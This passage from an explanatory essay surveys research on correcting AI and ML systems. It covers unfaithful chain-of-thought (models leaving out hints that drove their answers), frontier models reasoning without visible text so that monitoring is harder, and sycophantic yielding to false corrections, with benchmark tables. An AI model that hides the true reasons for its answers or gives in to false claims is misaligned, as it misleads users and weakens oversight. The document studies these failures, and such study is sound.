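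Even when an edit changes the answer, the original text may not have been the reason for the original answer. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, follow chains of facts about invented names and write down each name it reached. When they replaced a written name, the final answer changed to match it in 88% of cases. They also kept the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activity at that name with activity from a run that had produced the other name. This changed the answer as predicted in 77% of cases.

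The difference may arise because a model can read an edited name and follow it, even if it hadn't relied on the old one. The 88% is good enough for a user who only wants a better answer, but the lower figure is a better guide to why the model gave its first answer. An even smaller model did worse on the internal test, with 68% for chains of two facts and 30% for chains of six.

### Reasons that the text leaves out

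A user can't correct a reason that the system doesn't show. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models multiple-choice questions with planted hints, such as an answer suggested by the user. When a hint changed the answer, the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues that Young builds on, the rates were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates are approximate because three automatic methods of classifying the same cases gave results up to 13 percentage points apart.

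Which text the user reads also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares models' thinking text with their final answers in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the result. In 55% of cases, only the thinking text acknowledged the hint, and in 12% neither text did, so someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint about two thirds of the time. If a model adopted Alice's wrong guess and justified it with a textbook argument, she could correct every line of the argument without affecting the model's tendency to agree with her.

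In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves users with less reasoning to correct.

### Explanations that help predict decisions

Models' explanations of their own answers do contain useful information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks such as judging from a short description whether a patient has heart disease. Other language models then predicted the tested model's answer for a similar patient, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The measure is

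gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of error that explanations remove. Raising accuracy from 70% to 80%, for instance, removes 10 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 33%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Most of the gain didn't require special self-knowledge, because explanations by other models that had given the same answer worked almost as well. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 36% with their own explanations and 32% with those of other models.

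Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it shouldn't take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

There is some evidence that explanations improve with model size. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models how an input would have to change for their answer to change. With each doubling in size, the suggested edits had the predicted effect about 12 percentage points more often. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend in some open models but no clear one among commercial models.

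However, an explanation can predict a system's decisions even if a user can't change those decisions by correcting it. A fuel gauge predicts when a car will stop, but moving the needle won't keep the car running.

### Testing the decision itself

To settle whether a particular correction worked, a user can test the system on new inputs where the bad reason and the good one lead to different answers. Alice needs messages like these:

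| New message | Folder if the program uses "hockey" | Folder if it still uses "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| From Bob, about the budget | Not sports | Sports |
| From Carol, about hockey | Sports | Not sports |

If no such cases exist, the user can often make some, for instance by removing the source tag from a horse photograph and adding it to a picture of a car. Heo and colleagues did this by pairing each digit with the wrong decoy, and Mayne and colleagues by swapping the men and women. The alteration itself can affect the result. For the sugar beet leaves, different replacement backgrounds produced very different accuracies. Real examples are better where they exist, and otherwise it helps to try several alterations.

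The test should report results for each kind of case separately. Heo and colleagues found that the gradient penalty hardly changed average accuracy on photographs of skin lesions (77.3% to 76.4%). But accuracy on harmless lesions without a coloured patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, while accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%.

A system that uses the bad reason only some of the time can still pass a single test. If it uses that reason in 10% of the cases where the two reasons disagree, ten tests chosen at random from those cases have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of all missing the problem. With thirty tests, the chance falls to about 4%.

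## When does a correction make the system worse?

A correction can affect the system's decisions and still do harm. It may change cases the user wasn't thinking about, contradict an earlier correction, or be wrong. Examples include edited news profiles and faulty marks on images. Users can easily miss the harm because they are looking at the case they just fixed.

### A fix for one case that harms others

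Qu, Arguello and Wang give the example of product reviews in which the word "problems" predicts a positive opinion. A user who sees "problems" among the reasons for a positive prediction will probably want to remove it. But if many satisfied buyers write "no problems", the word was useful, and removing it will make the program misclassify some of their reviews.

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, had 25 people with machine learning experience choose words for a program that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Each person's program had learned from 400 reviews and used about 6,460 words and phrases. Participants saw 56 of the most informative words. Each word came with ten snippets from reviews and the F1 scores the program would get with and without it, measured on 100 other reviews. Participants kept or removed the word, and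 the program retrained before showing the next one.

They removed 28 words on average. The F1 score on the 100 reviews rose from 0.767 to 0.807, so the program seemed to be improving. On 2,500 reviews that weren't used to choose which words to remove, the score fell from 0.774 to 0.763. That fall wasn't statistically significant, but there was no sign of the earlier gain on these reviews.

A sample of 100 reviews is too small to judge single words. Keeping or removing a word typically changed the score by 0.04 or 0.05, a difference that a handful of reviews could cause. Someone who keeps choosing the higher score fits the program to the quirks of those 100 reviews. Participants gave a word's emotional tone about three times as much weight as the scores, but using their own knowledge in this way didn't prevent the problem.

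Wu and colleagues then simulated such choices 97,200 times, using film reviews, tweets and emails. On average, changing the features helped slightly with samples of 500 texts and hurt with samples of 5,000. This fits the results for EluciDebug, whose users started with only ten labelled messages.

Wu and colleagues suggest showing users how the whole model behaves before inviting changes, and treating each change as uncertain evidence instead of a command. They didn't test either idea. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, by Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), offers a way to do the first, called explanatory guided learning:

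1. The program groups the data into clusters and summarises its predictions for each one. For Alice, one line might read "messages that mention goals: sports".
2. The user looks for a cluster where the prediction seems wrong and supplies an example from it with the right label, such as a project message about sales goals.
3. The program retrains, updates the summary and asks again.

Active learning can miss mistakes that the model makes with confidence. The user then sees a series of good predictions with good explanations and concludes that the whole model is good. Popordanoska and colleagues call this narrative bias.

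One test of the method used artificial data with 941 blue points and 100 red ones, which formed 25 separate clumps. A model trained on a few of the clumps was uncertain only around those, so active learning kept selecting points near them to be labeled and found only some of the other clumps. With a summary of ten clusters, a simulated user could point out mistakes elsewhere, and the model eventually did as well as one trained on all the data.

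The simulated user chose a cluster with m mistakes with probability proportional to exp(θm), where a larger θ means a better understanding of the summary. The method still worked well with θ at 0.1, where a user choosing between a cluster with ten mistakes and one with five would pick the one with ten only 62% of the time.

Real people might misread the summary in less random ways. Some evidence comes from users of a related tool, which displays the whole dataset as a map. *AnchorViz* (Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues, 2019) found that the tool helped people discover errors and, early in training, build comparable classifiers with fewer labels and more generalisable features.

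### When corrections contradict each other

Suppose Alice's program has the rule "if a message mentions hockey, file it under sports", and she adds "if a message is from Bob, file it in the Bob folder". The rules conflict only when a message from Bob mentions hockey.

*Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* (Rago and Martinez, 2024) approaches such conflicts with a branch of logic that studies how to revise a set of beliefs while keeping it consistent. It describes three policies that would treat Alice's rules differently.

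| Policy | Possible result | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous: the new rule wins | All Bob's messages go to his folder, and other people's hockey messages go to sports | The old answer for Bob's hockey messages |
| Sceptical: the old rule wins | All hockey messages go to sports, and Bob's other messages go to his folder | Part of Alice's correction |
| Balanced: either rule can change | Bob's hockey messages may go to either folder, and the rest follow their own rule | A definite answer for Bob's hockey messages |

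Alice wants hockey to come first, so the sceptical policy happens to be right. Her new rule was too broad, and the credulous policy would follow her words but not her intention. If she had changed her mind about hockey, the credulous policy would be right. The two rules don't show whether she has changed her mind, so the program should ask her.

Belief change theory also has principles for judging a revision. One is that the program should drop a rule only if it contributes to a conflict, which suits all three policies. Another is that the revised set should contain only old rules and the new one. Even in Alice's small example, this means that under the credulous policy the program couldn't narrow the hockey rule to "hockey, unless from Bob", because that would be a third rule. It would have to delete the hockey rule, and other people's hockey messages would no longer go to their folder.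 Rago and Martinez therefore propose a looser version that allows the program to narrow an old rule.

Their work is theoretical, with no experiments. It revises a set of rules that describes a classifier rather than the classifier itself, so a neural network would still need retraining. The most practical remedy with a long record is the comparison with stored cases used in ripple-down rules.

### When the user is wrong

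Kulesza and colleagues' principle of always honouring feedback makes sense for Alice's folders, because she decides where her mail goes, but not for facts. If she tells an assistant that 72 divided by 8 is 8, it shouldn't accept the correction.

Language models vary greatly in how well they resist false corrections. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 200 problems about forces in trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up bridges and roofs. The models first solved the problems themselves, then saw a correct solution from a supposed student who insisted it was wrong because friends, the professor and the textbook all had a different answer.

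| Model | Solved the problem | Confirmed the student's correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

Models rejected correct solutions even to problems they had solved themselves, at rates from 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 50.0% (GLM-5.3-Flash). So a model that can find the right answer won't necessarily defend it. The test may overstate how readily models give in, because Apostolakis and colleagues didn't check how often each model rejects correct work when a student asks neutrally. A student who truthfully reported a textbook's answer would also be giving the model real evidence.

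*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested the effect of objecting to an answer separately from the effect of supplying a different one. When users of several smaller models stated an answer, the models tended to adopt it, whether it was right or wrong. Saying only that an answer was wrong unsettled correct answers but fixed few wrong ones. In one test, a model had made 81 mistakes that it repeated when asked again. Asking several more times fixed two of them and starting a new chat fixed none, while stating the right answer fixed 75–95%, depending on the wording. Users can therefore easily correct such a model by stating the answer, but they can mislead it just as easily if they are wrong.

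#### What reduces yielding

Instructions have mixed effects. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports that telling a Qwen model not to defer to the user raised its share of correct answers by up to 7.2 percentage points. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) found that having models take a third-person perspective reduced yielding by up to 63.8% in debates. But in *Room to Reconsider* (2026), telling a small model not to change its answer without a reason made no measurable difference.

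Training a model to resist pressure from users can also make it less likely to accept valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", the models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their correct answers. When the models were wrong and received a reference note with evidence, they corrected 54–64% of their answers. When the user presented the same note as an opinion, the models corrected 40–56%.

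Ma and colleagues then trained the models on examples of keeping a correct answer under pressure. In the worst case, on a set of fact-checking questions, one model yielded to pressure 33 percentage points less often but also accepted evidence 49 to 54 points less often. Training on both resisting pressure and accepting evidence worked better, but it improved both abilities in only 9 of 16 combinations of model and question set. The model that yielded least before training usually yielded more afterwards.

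Allowing models to write longer replies may ease this trade-off. *Room to Reconsider* found that when replies were too short for the models to finish reasoning, the same tendency led them to abandon right answers and to fix wrong ones, so suppressing one suppressed the other. With longer replies, one could change without the other, and in most settings the models fixed more answers than they spoiled. The tests covered only models with up to 8 billion parameters.

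A model could also check the user's claim against a source. In Tran's tests, a retrieved sentence that contained the right answer corrected 67–76% of persistent mistakes. A sentence without it corrected at most 16% and could turn up to 70% of correct answers into wrong ones. A model without the right answer can't easily distinguish the two kinds of sentence. Evidence from the user needs checking too. In *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), objections with citations led to the most switches from right answers to wrong ones.

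### Many users, one model

Suppose Alice's company shares one mail filter. She wants the word "goal" to count towards sports, while a colleague wants it to count towards projects. Both are right about their own mail. If the filter always applies the latest correction, they will keep undoing each other's corrections, and a compromise may suit neither. The obvious solution is to apply corrections based on preference only to the mail of the person who made them.

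Corrections of fact are worth sharing. If one employee reports a fraudulent message, the filter can protect everyone. But a fraudster with access to an account could mark fraudulent messages as safe, and a policy of accepting every correction would spread that one too.

Rago and Martinez recommend the credulous policy for a single developer, the balanced one for a small group testing a model, and the sceptical one for a model already in wide use. Under the sceptical policy, a user can fill a gap but can't overturn what the system already contains. This protects the model from mistaken and dishonest users, but it also stops users from correcting existing mistakes they have noticed, including any confounder that the developers missed.

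Rago and Martinez warn that accepting only part of a correction could also bias the system, if a user means a rule for a whole population but the system adopts it only for a subgroup, such as an ethnic minority. They leave open how to handle a long series of corrections from different people.

### Damage that nobody notices

Users can undo a harmful correction only if they know it did harm. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested how well 280 participants could judge this, using a simple computer game. An agent moved around a grid, scoring points for collecting blue and green balls and losing points for red balls, lava and each step.

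Participants watched the agent play and entered a better move wherever they disagreed with it. The program then searched a set of previously trained agents for the one whose moves matched the most corrections, and offered it as the update. This happened five times. One group was only notified that the agent had changed. The other three groups saw the old and new agents play side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups saw them play on the board the participant had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two agents' scores differed most.

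Many updates made the agent worse. In the group that received only a notice, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the corrected board, but only 65% improved its average score over 18 boards.

When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw the corrected board again rejected the update only 42.0% of the time, even though the researchers had warned everyone that updates could do harm. People who saw the board with the largest difference rejected it 72.7% of the time. Seeing the corrected board again was better for judging that board, and people who saw it were more likely to feel that they understood the effect of their feedback. So a demonstration can be more satisfying but less useful for deciding whether to keep an update.

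The final agents averaged 9.77 points in the group that saw the largest differences, 9.02 in the group that saw random boards and 8.11 in the group that received only a notice. The last group couldn't reject an update, which probably explains some of its disadvantage.

Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing board because they had a fixed scoring rule. Alice's mail has no such score, but before she accepts a change, her program can run the old and new versions on her stored messages and list those that would change folder. If she adds "goal" to the sports list because of one hockey message, the program might list thirty project messages about sales goals that would be wrongly moved.

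EluciDebug's undo button helps with mistakes that users notice soon. If Alice discovers in June that a change she made in March was wrong, undoing every step back to March would also remove the good corrections she has made since. A program that stores each correction separately can remove only the wrong one and recalculate.
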